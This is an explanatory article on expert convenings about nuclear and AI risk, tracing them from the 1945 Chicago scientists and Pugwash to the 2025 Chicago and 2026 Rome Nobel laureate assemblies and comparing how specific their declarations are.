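# Nobel Laureate Assemblies and Expert Convenings on Nuclear and AI Risk

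## What expert convenings on existential threats are

Expert convenings on existential threats are meetings at which scientists, former officials and other specialists develop advice on dangers that could destroy civilisation or the human species. The practice goes back to Chicago in August 1945, when physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb met to discuss what to tell the public about it. Nuclear war has been the main subject since. The advice is intended for governments, which usually have no duty to respond. The largest recent examples are the two assemblies of Nobel laureates and nuclear specialists, in Chicago in July 2025 and at Castel Gandolfo and Rome in July 2026, where participants discussed artificial intelligence (AI) alongside nuclear weapons.

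People use "existential threat" in two senses. The strict sense is a danger to the survival of humanity. University of Chicago Magazine's *Life itself*, an account of the 2025 assembly, describes the university's Existential Risk Laboratory as a group that studies "threats to humanity's long-term survival". The looser sense also includes the collapse of civilisation, which some people would survive. Both senses appear in nuclear appeals, which warned in 1955 of an end to the human race and in 2024 of an end to "human civilization as we know it". The appeals recommend much the same steps in either case.

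A convening is a meeting that a private, academic or religious body calls so that selected people can discuss a policy problem. Nobody elects the participants, so a government that dislikes their advice can question how they were chosen.

### Five forms

Meetings of experts have different purposes, and it is easy to judge one by the standard of another. In a public appeal, well-known people sign a text to alarm the public and pressure leaders. A closed consultation brings specialists together without press or public to examine a problem and agree on advice. In a Track II dialogue, citizens of rival states talk unofficially. An official advisory panel is not strictly a convening, because a government or an intergovernmental body appoints it, but it is the natural comparison because the body that appointed it asked for its report. Structured elicitation collects experts' judgements by a fixed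 procedure, usually as separate numerical estimates that the organiser combines.

| Form | Purpose | Members | Secrecy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public appeal | Warn the public, press leaders | Signatories with known names | None | Declaration |
| Closed consultation | Work out advice | Invited specialists, former officials | Closed session | Report or declaration |
| Track II dialogue | Keep rivals talking, try out ideas | Unofficial citizens of rival states | Usually confidential | Ideas for officials, often no public text |
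| Official advisory panel | Answer a government's question | Appointed experts | The appointing body decides | Report to that body |
| Structured elicitation | Measure what experts believe | Experts who answer separately | Answers often anonymous | Combined estimates |

Organisers mix these forms. The Chicago participants, for example, talked in private for two days and published a declaration on the third.

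Unlike the other kinds of convening, structured elicitation does not require its participants to agree. This is useful when a conclusion depends on an uncertain estimate. In 2026, at the annual Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings for laureates and young scientists in southern Germany, the physicist David Gross put the annual probability of nuclear war at about two per cent and concluded that civilisation has a "half-life" of 34 years, according to Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament* (2026). His arithmetic is correct. If the probability of war is p in every year, the chance of n years without war is (1 − p)^n, which falls to one half after about 34 years when p is 0.02. At one per cent, Gross's figure for the end of the twentieth century, the half-life is 69 years. The result depends on p, which here is one physicist's judgement. An organiser of a structured elicitation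 would ask many experts separately and publish the spread of their answers. Those answers would still be opinion, but readers could see how far the experts disagree. The signatories of a declaration must instead agree on wording, and a phrase such as "a significant probability" can cover estimates as different as one per cent and twenty per cent.

### Secrecy and the tracks of diplomacy

Private discussions usually follow the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute for international affairs that adopted it in 1927. Participants may use what they heard, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of anyone else who attended. RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide from the American research institute Resources for the Future, summarises this as keeping confidential who was there but not what they said. Many people mistake the rule for full secrecy, but organisers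 who want something stricter hold a meeting off the record. Chatham House holds most of its own events on the record.

The term "Track II" comes from the American diplomat Joseph Montville, who first used it in print in 1981. Track I is official diplomacy between governments. *Track Two Diplomacy* (Montville, 2006) quotes his fuller 1987 definition, in which unofficial participants help leaders by exploring solutions out of public view and without having to bargain for advantage. He also wanted them to educate public opinion so that leaders can more safely take risks for peace, a task he thought most practitioners neglected. He insisted that none of this replaces official diplomacy.

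Track 1.5 dialogues fall between the two, though definitions vary. Pacific Forum (2024), a policy institute that has run such talks, notes the disagreement and offers the rule of thumb that officials attend in their private capacity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* defines them more loosely as less formal meetings between government representatives and outside experts. Its main example is a dialogue on nuclear strategy between Chinese and American participants that ran from 2004 to 2019 and included serving and retired officials and military officers, as well as think-tank experts. The aim of such talks can be modest, and they can succeed without affecting any government decision. Pacific Forum's account of US–China talks says they were premised on Americans needing to know what China wanted and feared, and concedes that the answers would not determine US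 policy.

The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began with unofficial contacts started by a Norwegian scholar, and officials later took over the talks. Montville considers Oslo the most famous success of Track II, or unofficial, diplomacy. He also sees it as a lesson in Track II's limits, because the trust that grew between the negotiators did not spread to the Israeli and Palestinian publics. The United States Institute of Peace points out that Track II talks carry no official weight. Participants can therefore say things that officials cannot, but are unable to commit anyone to an agreement.

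### Nuclear terms

Most of this advice concerns a few technical ideas. Deterrence means trying to prevent an attack by threatening retaliation so severe that no enemy would risk it. Strategists call it mutually assured destruction when each of two states could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

Arms control limits the number, type or deployment of weapons but leaves states armed, whereas disarmament removes the weapons. People who want disarmament often support arms control as a step toward it, while many officials support arms control because it makes deterrence more stable. People can therefore support the same treaty but disagree about what it should lead to. Verification means checking whether the other side is keeping an agreement, for instance with satellites, seismometers or on-site inspectors.

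Nuclear command and control means the people, sensors, computers and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of its nuclear weapons. Under a policy of launch on warning, a state would fire its missiles after its sensors report an incoming attack but before the enemy warheads land, so that the missiles aren't destroyed on the ground. This means a leader may have to act on a false alarm. Gross recalled at Lindau that many of the weapons deployed at the end of the Cold War were on alert with warning times of just 20 minutes. Decision time, the part of that period a leader has to choose a response, is even shorter.

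### From Chicago in 1945 to Mainau in 2024

On 7 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Hiroshima, the physicist John Simpson called a meeting of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago to discuss how to inform the public and policymakers. They formed the Atomic Scientists of Chicago in September and in December began publishing what is now the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose archive page gives these dates. By then, Simpson and Eugene Rabinowitch, the magazine's first editor, had argued in *Life* magazine that scientists were morally obliged to warn the public and policymakers, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. They wanted fellow scientists to help shape policy and the public to learn what the bombings meant for humanity, according to Fairewinds' summary, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

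The hydrogen bomb gave the scientists a new reason to speak. In December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell warned of its danger in a BBC broadcast, "Man's Peril". McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* traces Russell's wish for an authoritative scientific statement to that broadcast. He, Albert Einstein and nine others issued the statement, the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, on 9 July 1955. They asked scientists to meet at a conference and assess the danger. They also asked governments to acknowledge publicly that a world war could not further their purposes, and to find peaceful means of settling every dispute.

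The Russell–Einstein Manifesto argued that the real remedy was to give up war, and that banning the bomb would not be enough. It said that agreements not to use hydrogen bombs would not survive the outbreak of war, because both sides would start making them at once and a side that did not would lose. Abolishing the weapons was therefore only a first step, useful because it would reduce the fear of sudden attack "if each side believed that the other had carried it out sincerely". That belief would have to come from verification. Two of the eleven signatories qualified their agreement in three footnotes. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie wanted to renounce war only as a means of settling differences between states, and wanted everyone to agree to any limits on sovereignty. The geneticist Hermann Muller accepted a reduction of armaments only if it was balanced and covered all of them.

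Six days later, on 15 July 1955, eighteen Nobel laureates presented the first Mainau Declaration on an island in Lake Constance. According to the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Mainau Declaration 2024 on Nuclear Weapons* (2024), Otto Hahn, whose experiments had led to the discovery of nuclear fission, drafted it with Max Born, who had also signed the Manifesto. Google Arts & Culture credits Werner Heisenberg with the initiative to invite the laureates whose work dealt with nuclear research, which is compatible with that account. The signatories addressed political leaders in East and West and asked all nations to renounce force as a last resort. In the passage that Environmental History's *This Day in History* reproduces, they granted that fear of the weapons was perhaps preserving the peace, but called it a delusion to think that fear could do so for long.

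The number of signatories rose to 52 within a year. Hahn had already made a radio appeal that February, broadcast in several countries, hoping to bring leaders to the negotiating table. The Max Planck Society's *Science's appeal against war* reports that the public approved but the arms race grew. This shows that public approval is a poor measure of influence on governments, though the appeals may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how the arms race would have gone without them.

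The conference that Russell and Einstein had asked for took place in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, after plans for a meeting in India fell through. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton, who was born in the village, paid for it. Twenty-two scientists attended, according to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, and the list of names that Thinkers' Lodge (1957) preserves with their statement covers ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Four of the eleven signatories of the Manifesto are on the list, as is Rabinowitch of the *Bulletin*. The participants called for an end to the arms race. In a 1957 memoir that *The Scientist* later printed as *Leo Szilard: The First Pugwash*, the physicist Leo Szilard wrote that he especially valued the informal talks, where a listener could answer with a frown or a smile instead of words. The meetings became a series,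 the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Members of its national groups take part as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, which makes Pugwash a Track II dialogue, though it predates the term.

Physicians organised later and chose a narrower scope. Letters between the cardiologists Bernard Lown of the United States and Yevgeny Chazov of the Soviet Union led to a meeting of American and Soviet doctors in Geneva in December 1980. *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1986), the history in the Nobel Foundation's yearbook, gives the number present as six, while IPPNW, the organisation they founded there, lists seven. The doctors agreed to deal only with nuclear war, to spread the same factual information in East and West, and to take no position on any government's specific policies. At their first congress, in Virginia in March 1981,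 participants mainly called on their own profession to study and teach the medical effects of nuclear war and bring them to policymakers' attention. They also proposed work towards an international law against the use of nuclear weapons, according to City, University of London's *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW)*. The organisation received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 for spreading authoritative information.

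In July 2024 thirty laureates in physics and chemistry signed a new Mainau Declaration, and by late September the list had 104 names. They addressed "the people and leaders of the world", a wider audience than in 1955. They asked for a commitment that nuclear weapons would never be used again, which is less than the 1955 laureates' request that nations renounce force. Both declarations end with the warning that nations which refuse "will cease to exist". Neither proposed a treaty or set a deadline, so it is hard to say what partial compliance would look like. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) reports that Gross and the astronomer Brian Schmidt, who had helped to initiate the 2024 text, went on to propose the Chicago assembly, whose participants adopted nine more specific recommendations.

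### Epistemic communities

Why would a government listen to any of these people? The standard answer in political science comes from Peter Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. An epistemic community, in his definition, is a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy in it. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

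- values and principles that give them a reason to act
- causal beliefs about what produces the problem, from which they infer what a given policy would do
- standards for weighing evidence and deciding what counts as valid knowledge
- a common policy enterprise, a set of practices directed at the problem in the belief that human welfare will gain

IPPNW fits the description fairly well. Its founders shared a professional duty to preserve life, medical knowledge of what nuclear weapons do to people, medicine's standards of evidence, and the aim of preventing nuclear war. The 104 signatories of 2024, who include economists, a novelist and playwright, and winners of the Peace Prize, fit it less well. They clearly share a value and an aim, but their text is short and does not indicate that they share a causal analysis of how a nuclear war would start. Most of them won their prizes for work on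 other subjects.

Haas's mechanism begins when officials do not understand a technical problem and so cannot tell where their country's interest lies. They turn to specialists, who interpret the problem and either identify the national interest outright or point out the features of the issue from which officials can deduce it. Some specialists then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view becomes routine. One government's change of policy can also alter the interests and behaviour of others. Haas held that officials facing such problems need experts to explain how a physical or social process works and what a given action would lead to, not to guess at a rival's intentions or the probability of discrete events. On this view, a study of how a nuclear exchange would affect the climate may be more useful to a minister than a figure such as Gross's two per cent,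 which may frighten him without giving him anything he can use.

Haas also argued that although experts may influence the form of a policy, how far states follow them depends strongly on the distribution of power. He cited a case study in the same issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, as a warning that experts' agreement was possible only in areas "removed from the political whirl". Nuclear weapons are far from such an area because they are a highly political subject.

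Yet Emanuel Adler, in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), an article in the same issue, chose nuclear arms control as a case of success. He argued that an American epistemic community played a key role in creating the shared international understanding and practice of arms control. He reasoned, persuasively, that because no nuclear war had taken place, leaders' expectations of one depended on theories and abstract models, which the experts made. This gave the experts a chance to shape policy that they would not have had on a subject with a record of experience, such as the conduct of a tank battle. That chance may not last, because a government with its own weapons laboratories and strategists can choose which experts to believe.

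The evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) reviewed two decades of research and found that most scholars had studied only groups of scientists and only single cases. A single case can show that experts were present when a policy changed, but not how often experts of equal standing, with equally good arguments, met without changing policy.

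The whole record of expert meetings, including the failures, should be examined to determine under what conditions they change what a government does. Agreement between advice and policy is not enough to show influence, because a government may adopt a measure it already wanted and welcome the experts as cover. The meeting must have affected the decision in some way, such as through a participant who advised a minister, a paper that reached a negotiator, or an official who came home with a different view of the problem. The agreements on nuclear testing and missile defence are the classic cases in which scientists claim to have had such influence.

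## How the Chicago and Rome assemblies were organised

The organisers and participants of the 2025 and 2026 assemblies published enough for an outsider to trace each one from the first idea to the finished declaration. Several people worked on both, but the declarations differ considerably in their requests and in how precise those requests are.

### Chicago, July 2025

Gross, Schmidt and Daniel Holz first proposed an assembly, according to Physics Today's *Nobel laureates issue declaration for the prevention of nuclear war* (2025). Holz, an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago, founded its Existential Risk Laboratory. He also chairs the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* board that helps to set the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself. University of Chicago Magazine reports that Gross wanted to do more after the Mainau Declaration of July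 2024, and that he and Schmidt both thought the public had become complacent about nuclear war. Planning began that autumn. No particular crisis prompted it, according to the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

Gross believes that fear drove disarmament. At the assembly's public session, he argued that frightened people marched in the streets during the Cold War and demanded that their leaders act, whereas most people under 40 now know next to nothing about the danger (CBS News, *Nobel Laureates, experts gather at University of Chicago, call for action*, 2025). The organisers wanted recommendations that officials could use as well as a public appeal, so they put together a committee that could write them.

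It had nine members and an observer, according to the home page of the Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War. Gross, Schmidt and Juan Manuel Santos, a former president of Colombia, had won Nobel prizes. Two members came from organisations that had won the Peace Prize: Karen Hallberg, an Argentine physicist, is secretary general of Pugwash, and Masako Wada, who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, is assistant secretary general of Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese survivors' organisation. The other four members were specialists in nuclear risk or policy, so the meeting was planned with expert help from the start. They were Holz; Alexandra Bell, who heads the *Bulletin*; Francesca Giovannini of Harvard; and Scott Sagan of Stanford. The observer was Owen Gaffney of Nobel Prize Outreach, which publicises the prizes.

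The main organisers, apart from the laureates, were Pugwash, the *Bulletin* and the Existential Risk Laboratory, and Pugwash also names the Outrider Foundation as a host. It is less clear who funded the assembly. Physicians for Social Responsibility, an American doctors' group that advertised the public session, listed all four as sponsors, along with the Hewlett Foundation, the University of Chicago and the Nobel Prize organisation, but gave no sums. The assembly's home page also carried the logo of the Carnegie Corporation of New York, which like Hewlett is a large grant-making foundation. The university's listing is odd because the organisers said in their FAQ that it was neither an organiser nor a sponsor.

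The organisers chose the place and date of the Chicago assembly for their historical associations. The first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction took place at the University of Chicago in 1942, and Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the first Pugwash conference, was one of the university's trustees. The last day of the meeting, 16 July 2025, was the 80th anniversary of the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion. The anniversary also gave the participants a deadline, since releasing the text a week later would hardly have had the same effect.

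The organisers say about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts attended. UChicago News reports that 13 laureates and 40 experts issued the declaration on the final day. These lower figures may cover only those who signed that afternoon, though this is a guess. The experts included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and Jeffrey Lewis, who studies nuclear programmes in East Asia, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Experts Join Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). Cardinal Silvano Maria Tomasi, a retired Vatican diplomat who advises Pope Leo XIV on nuclear issues, also took part.

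For two and a half days the participants met in closed session. Experts briefed the laureates, few of whom had worked on nuclear policy, in off-the-record panels, and the whole group then worked out its recommendations. Pugwash lists eight panel topics:

- nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause
- AI in nuclear command systems
- missile defence
- nuclear testing
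- deterrence doctrines
- the psychology of decisions in a crisis
- weapons in space
- gaps in diplomacy among the nuclear powers

Most of these topics have a matching paragraph in the declaration, but deterrence doctrine does not. The participants conceded in their preamble that fear of nuclear war has "played a role in preserving some stability", and called permanent reliance on it a reckless gamble, but they asked no government to change its doctrine. This may be because nuclear specialists have long disagreed about deterrence. The other topics may match partly because Pugwash published its list after the meeting and could have described the panels with the finished text in mind.

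Holz told University of Chicago Magazine that "we easily could have ended up with no declaration, no consensus," and that the outcome was unclear until the very end. Outsiders cannot see which clauses caused the trouble, but some ideas that participants discussed were left out. UChicago News reports that the members called for satellites and AI to help monitor possible nuclear tests, but the declaration contains no such request. Tomasi told reporters that an interfaith group might witness disarmament inspections, and that regional networks of religious leaders could watch for early signs of an arms race (Martin 2025, *Nobel laureates*). The final text mentions communities of faith only among the groups that should put pressure on leaders.

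The remaining proposals were mostly familiar. Chiara Fargnoli, who attended for BASIC, a British think tank on nuclear policy, pointed out in *Chicago Nuclear Weapons Conference* that many of them had already appeared elsewhere, including in reports by young members of BASIC's own network. Some of the requests are also deliberately modest. The one on nuclear testing mainly asks states to continue not testing, and Giovannini defended it by saying that in a crisis "just stopping the slide is good enough".

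The public part of the assembly filled the afternoon of 16 July. It began with a moment of silence for the victims of nuclear weapons. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, then gave the keynote address. The declaration's first recommendation includes bringing the treaty into force, which cannot happen until nine more states ratify it, among them the United States, Russia and China. After the keynote the participants signed the declaration and took questions from the press. In the evening the Kronos Quartet and the singer Allison Russell gave a free concert, at which participants read accounts of nuclear near-misses.

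The organisers kept collecting signatures. The James Martin Center reported 100 laureate signatories by the end of July, and Physics Today counted 129 by the autumn, including 39 physics laureates. More than a hundred of these laureates had not been in Chicago, so they endorsed a text that others had finished. The number of nuclear expert signatories hardly grew. Physics Today counted 44, fewer than the 60 or so experts who attended, which suggests that some attendees did not sign. They may have objected to a clause or had employers who discourage signing such statements.

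### Nine, thirteen or fourteen recommendations

Accounts of the Chicago declaration differ on how many recommendations it contains. Pugwash and University of Chicago Magazine count nine, UChicago News and the James Martin Center count thirteen, and the assembly's home page gives fourteen.

Most of the disagreement comes from the layout. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) presents the recommendations in nine paragraphs, most of which cover one subject each. These paragraphs use the words "call on" to introduce fourteen requests: three each in the paragraphs on nuclear arsenals and on AI, two in the one on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and one in each of the other six.

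The count of thirteen is harder to explain. The James Martin Center's thirteen include the last of the fourteen requests, which it calls the final recommendation. That request is addressed to scientists, academics, civil society and communities of faith, and the other thirteen to states, so the Center did not reach its figure by counting only requests to states. Whoever made the count probably merged two of the others, perhaps the request to China and the separate one to Russia and the United States.

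Even fourteen is low if each action counts separately. The first request includes both restating a commitment to a moratorium on nuclear tests and bringing the test-ban treaty into force, and a government could easily do one without the other. Counted this way, the declaration contains about two dozen requests. Anyone who reports that governments have met "three of nine" or "three of fourteen" recommendations therefore needs to say how they counted.

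### Rome, July 2026

Sources differ on who organised the second assembly. IPPNW's *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) says the physicians' organisation initiated it with the Chicago assembly, whose organisers had kept the name, and the Vatican hosted it. Rome Reports' *Nobel Prize winners sign the Rome Declaration* gives the main role to the Domus Communis Foundation, whose president is Cardinal Tomasi. Both accounts could be right, because one body can propose a meeting and another run it. Free Times' *Vatican Hosts Global Summit of Nobel Laureates, AI Experts and Former Leaders* (2026), which reads like the organisers' publicity, describes the foundation as the general secretariat.

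Free Times also names twelve other participating organisations, including Pugwash, the *Bulletin*, the Existential Risk Laboratory, Harvard Medical School, two Catholic universities and the Buddhist movement Soka Gakkai International. Soka Gakkai's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on AI and Nuclear War* (2026) gives the same total, counting the movement and eleven other supporters. Some of the twelve are listed elsewhere as co-sponsors, which can mean that they contributed money, staff or only their names.

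Tomasi is the clearest personal link between the Church and the earlier meeting. He spoke in Chicago in July 2025, and his foundation ran the assembly in Rome a year later. Gross, Schmidt, Holz, Hallberg and Santos, all members of the Chicago committee, also took part in Rome. A couple of weeks before the Rome assembly, Gross and Schmidt appeared at Lindau with the chemist W. E. Moerner to warn of nuclear war. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings announced then that the assembly would continue its discussion of AI at the Vatican.

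The summit's theme came from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a letter of papal teaching titled *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity") and issued in May 2026. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) summarises the encyclical as calling for a worldwide effort to regulate AI in ways that protect human dignity, and urging governments, civil society and AI builders not to leave the main decisions to a technological elite. Free Times says that the summit was "born from" the encyclical, but the two were only two months apart, too short a time to assemble 200 people from several continents without earlier planning. The organisers more likely were already preparing a meeting and took the encyclical as its theme. IPPNW also gives an older reason for choosing the Vatican, which is the Church's support for abolishing nuclear weapons. The Holy See was the first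 state to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

More than 200 people attended the Rome assembly. The number of laureates is usually given as 30, but IPS Noticias' *De la era nuclear a la era de la IA* (2026) counts about 30 prizewinners and representatives of prizewinning organisations. Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026) also counts people and organisations together. There must therefore have been fewer than 30 individual laureates, perhaps not many more than in Chicago. Most of the growth was in other participants. They included about 20 AI specialists, some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Former heads of state, clergy and other representatives of several faiths, the secretary general of Amnesty International, and delegates from some 30 universities and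 research institutions also attended. The nuclear specialists included Tong Zhao and Manpreet Sethi of APLN, a network of policy experts on Asia and the Pacific. OSV News reports that a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences also took part, as did the actress Sharon Stone, as an honorary peace ambassador.

The first two days, 14 and 15 July, took place in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo. The opening session was about the encyclical. De Carvalho's (2026) report from the first day, *Nobel laureates, experts discuss nuclear war and AI at Borgo Laudato Si*, describes the panels that followed on nuclear war, the moral problems of AI in warfare and the loss of human control over AI, some of which included speakers from the AI companies. Representatives of different religions spoke on the second day. According to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear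 War*, participants repeatedly asked what meaningful human control is when AI affects the information people rely on.

Participants describe a mixture of open and closed sessions, although Free Times calls the discussions "conclave-style", which suggests that all of them were closed. Toni Erskine, an Australian professor of international relations, spoke on a panel and joined closed meetings about the text of the declaration. Her working group, "A New Architecture of Global Responsibility", discussed international institutions, AI regulation, international law, and the prospects for talks between the United States, Russia and China. The Australian National University's *Professor Toni Erskine speaks at Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on AI* describes the group's task as including "concrete institutional pathways" towards the declaration. In the final text, the participants supported a United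 Nations scientific panel on AI and called for more research and dialogue on new institutions. They did not propose an institution of their own or name the three countries.

Some of the declaration's wording predates the meeting. Clarke quotes the organisers' preparatory materials, which include the sentence "we are embarking on an equally dangerous AI race". The same sentence appears in the declaration's preamble. Large conferences normally start from prepared text, and this is probably necessary when 200 people have two days. But it means the participants edited and added to a case that the organisers had partly made for them.

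The organisers had also announced a longer title in advance, which several news reports used after the signing. It covered autonomous weapons, digital protocols and models of digital development as well as AI and nuclear weapons. The adopted text, Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), is narrower in scope. It has no clause on autonomous weapons outside the nuclear field, although a panel had discussed them, and nothing on digital protocols. The drafters misspelled the encyclical's name as "Magnifica Hunitas", so the last edit may have been hurried.

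On 16 July the participants moved to Rome's city hall, the Senatorial Palace on the Capitoline Hill. The mayor, Roberto Gualtieri, opened the session, and Holz spoke next, according to Magyar Kurír's *Béke az MI korában*. Cardinal Baldassare Reina, who governs the diocese of Rome on the Pope's behalf, said that no machine should be at the centre of decisions on which humanity's survival depends. The laureates present signed the declaration, and members of the public can now add their names online.

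The Australian National University mentions only laureates as signatories at the ceremony, although the text's heading, "Adopted by the participants", could suggest that everyone present endorsed it, including AI company staff. An Anthropic or OpenAI employee's presence at Castel Gandolfo is not evidence that the company accepts a clause on slowing down AI development.

### What the two declarations ask for

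| Subject | Chicago, 2025 | Rome, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | Keep the moratorium, bring the test-ban treaty into force | No request |
| US and Russian arsenals | Negotiate a successor to New START at once, respect its limits meanwhile | Resume arms control talks, no state named |
| China's arsenal | Begin substantive talks immediately | China not named |
| Missile defence | China, Russia and the US to forgo "massive investments" | No request |
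| Space | Reaffirm and update the Outer Space Treaty | No request |
| Alert and launch posture | No direct request | Lower alert levels, move away from launch on warning |
| AI in nuclear command | Human control, longer decision time, two people in any decision on nuclear use | A treaty against "reckless integration", no automated launch decision, safety reviews |
| AI development | Dialogue between states on AI's implications | Published principles and liability for developers, limits on automated AI research, a coordinated slowdown |
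| Abolition of nuclear weapons | A long-term goal | Negotiations in "an agreed and time-bound framework" |
| Crisis communications | More secure lines and more frequent talks | Strengthen them |
| Research | Study the effects of nuclear war | Study ways to govern AI internationally |
| People outside government | Scientists, civil society and faith groups to press leaders | Education and a larger role for young people |

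New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, was due to expire in February 2026. The Chicago participants could therefore ask the two governments to take a specific action within seven months. By July 2026 the treaty had lapsed. James Muller, a co-founder of IPPNW, said on the closing day in Rome that the two countries had no arms control treaty between them.

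The participants in Rome emphasised abolition more than those in Chicago did. They invoked the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined and which the Chicago declaration does not mention. The Chicago participants also wanted nuclear weapons eliminated eventually, but they presented their list as steps that leaders could take in the meantime. Hallberg, who helped to organise the Chicago meeting, told Physics Today that its recommendations were "urgent and realistic" but that total elimination was the only way to avoid a catastrophe.

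Because the Rome text has so many themes, each partner could present a different one as the main point. IPPNW's press release is about abolishing nuclear weapons, and its chair, Ruth Mitchell, argued that abolition is necessary because the integration of AI into nuclear systems "cannot be reversed". But the participants had also called for a treaty to limit that integration, which would be of little use if nobody could influence it. Clarke's headline for the magazine of the American Arms Control Association is about slowing two arms races.

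### Whether the larger meeting produced the vaguer text

A natural explanation for the differences is that larger and more varied groups have less in common and so agree on less. The two designs appear to fit this. Research and policy organisations ran the Chicago assembly, which had about 80 participants, three quarters of them nuclear experts. The Rome assembly had a religious host and more than 200 participants, including nuclear experts, AI researchers, clergy, former presidents and campaigners. The Chicago participants also met in closed session for two and a half days. Those in Rome divided two days between panels and drafting, and signed on the morning or early afternoon of the third.

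A recommendation is specific if it identifies who should act, what they should do and by when, so that an outsider could check whether they had done it. By this standard, the best clauses in the Chicago declaration are more specific than anything in the nuclear section from Rome. The Chicago declaration calls on "Russia and the United States" to "immediately" open talks on a successor to New START, and anyone who reads the news can tell whether they have. The participants in Rome called for negotiations on abolition within a time-bound framework but set no deadline, and they addressed "nuclear-armed states" without naming any.

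But Chicago's text is vague in places too. It does not define how large an investment in missile defence must be to count as "massive", and several of its requests are for more dialogue, which governments can claim to have met by holding one extra meeting. The Rome declaration is more specific on two subjects, alert levels and AI development. It calls for moving away from launch on warning, which is a definite change in how a military operates, even if outsiders would struggle to confirm it. The Chicago participants asked for nothing so concrete about alert levels. On AI development they asked only for dialogue, whereas those in Rome said that no organisation should start fully automated recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems) without the means to monitor and halt it. The larger meeting therefore produced a text that was more general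 on arms control but more specific on AI, so size alone probably does not explain the differences.

The Mainau Declaration of 2024 also counts against the explanation. Its first thirty signatories were a smaller and more uniform group than the later one in Chicago, yet their text was the most general of the three.

The share of participants who were specialists fits the three cases better. Nuclear experts were the majority in Chicago, where the recommendations on arms control were the most detailed. Only Rome had many AI specialists, and participants there went furthest on AI. The link is plausible, since proposing to keep New START's central limits during talks requires knowledge of the treaty. But this explanation was made after the fact, and with only three cases one can usually find some factor that fits.

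The organisers' intentions may matter as much. The Chicago organisers set out to produce "actionable, pragmatic recommendations". The announced aim in Rome was a set of guiding principles for AI, and the participants adopted six. A religious host might not want a list of treaty clauses either. According to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026), Schmidt said that he might reach a million people and the Pope two billion, and that the Vatican could bring together a range of people that arguably nobody else could. An organiser who wants that audience may reasonably prefer a text that bishops can read aloud, even if it is less useful to treaty negotiators.

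Comparing two meetings cannot separate these explanations, because the meetings differed in size, mix of participants, host, subject, purpose and drafting time. They were also not independent, since several people organised both. These organisers may have dropped the Chicago recommendations on testing, space and missile defence from the second assembly because they were already on record. Successive drafts from both meetings would be better evidence, as they would show whether the clauses lost detail as more people had to accept them or had little from the start.

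## How invitations, secrecy and consensus shape the discussion

Every organiser decides whom to invite, how much to keep confidential, and whether the participants must agree on a text. Studies of other committees and experiments on small groups give better evidence about these choices than the two assemblies can.

### Invitations

The guest list limits what a meeting can conclude. Participants will not draft a proposal that none of them supports, and they may never hear an objection that none of them holds. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked nuclear experts about ending the American president's power to order a nuclear launch without anyone else's approval. Sixty-four per cent thought this would make a nuclear catastrophe less likely, but eight per cent thought it would make one more likely, because the United States would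 respond more slowly in a crisis and its deterrent would be less credible. If an organiser picked ten people at random from a large group with the same split of views, the chance that none of them held the minority view would be 0.92^10, or about 43 per cent. Real organisers mostly choose people they know and agree with, so the chance is probably higher.

Small groups of specialists can discuss launch on warning without first having it explained, and members who have negotiated treaties know which clauses a government might accept. In a group of twenty, people can also answer one another, which most of an audience of 200 can't do. Critics of such groups mainly object that the members think alike, that important countries and opinions are missing, and that someone with an interest in the outcome is paying or taking part.

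Daniel Holz, one of the organisers of the Chicago assembly for the prevention of nuclear war, told University of Chicago Magazine that the community of nuclear experts "can be a little bit insular". He wanted laureates there partly because they would not be afraid to tell a specialist that an argument made no sense. Inviting them is a sensible way to counter jargon and lazy reasoning. It does less to widen the range of political opinion, since the laureates who accept such an invitation are unlikely to include many who think that larger arsenals would prevent a nuclear war.

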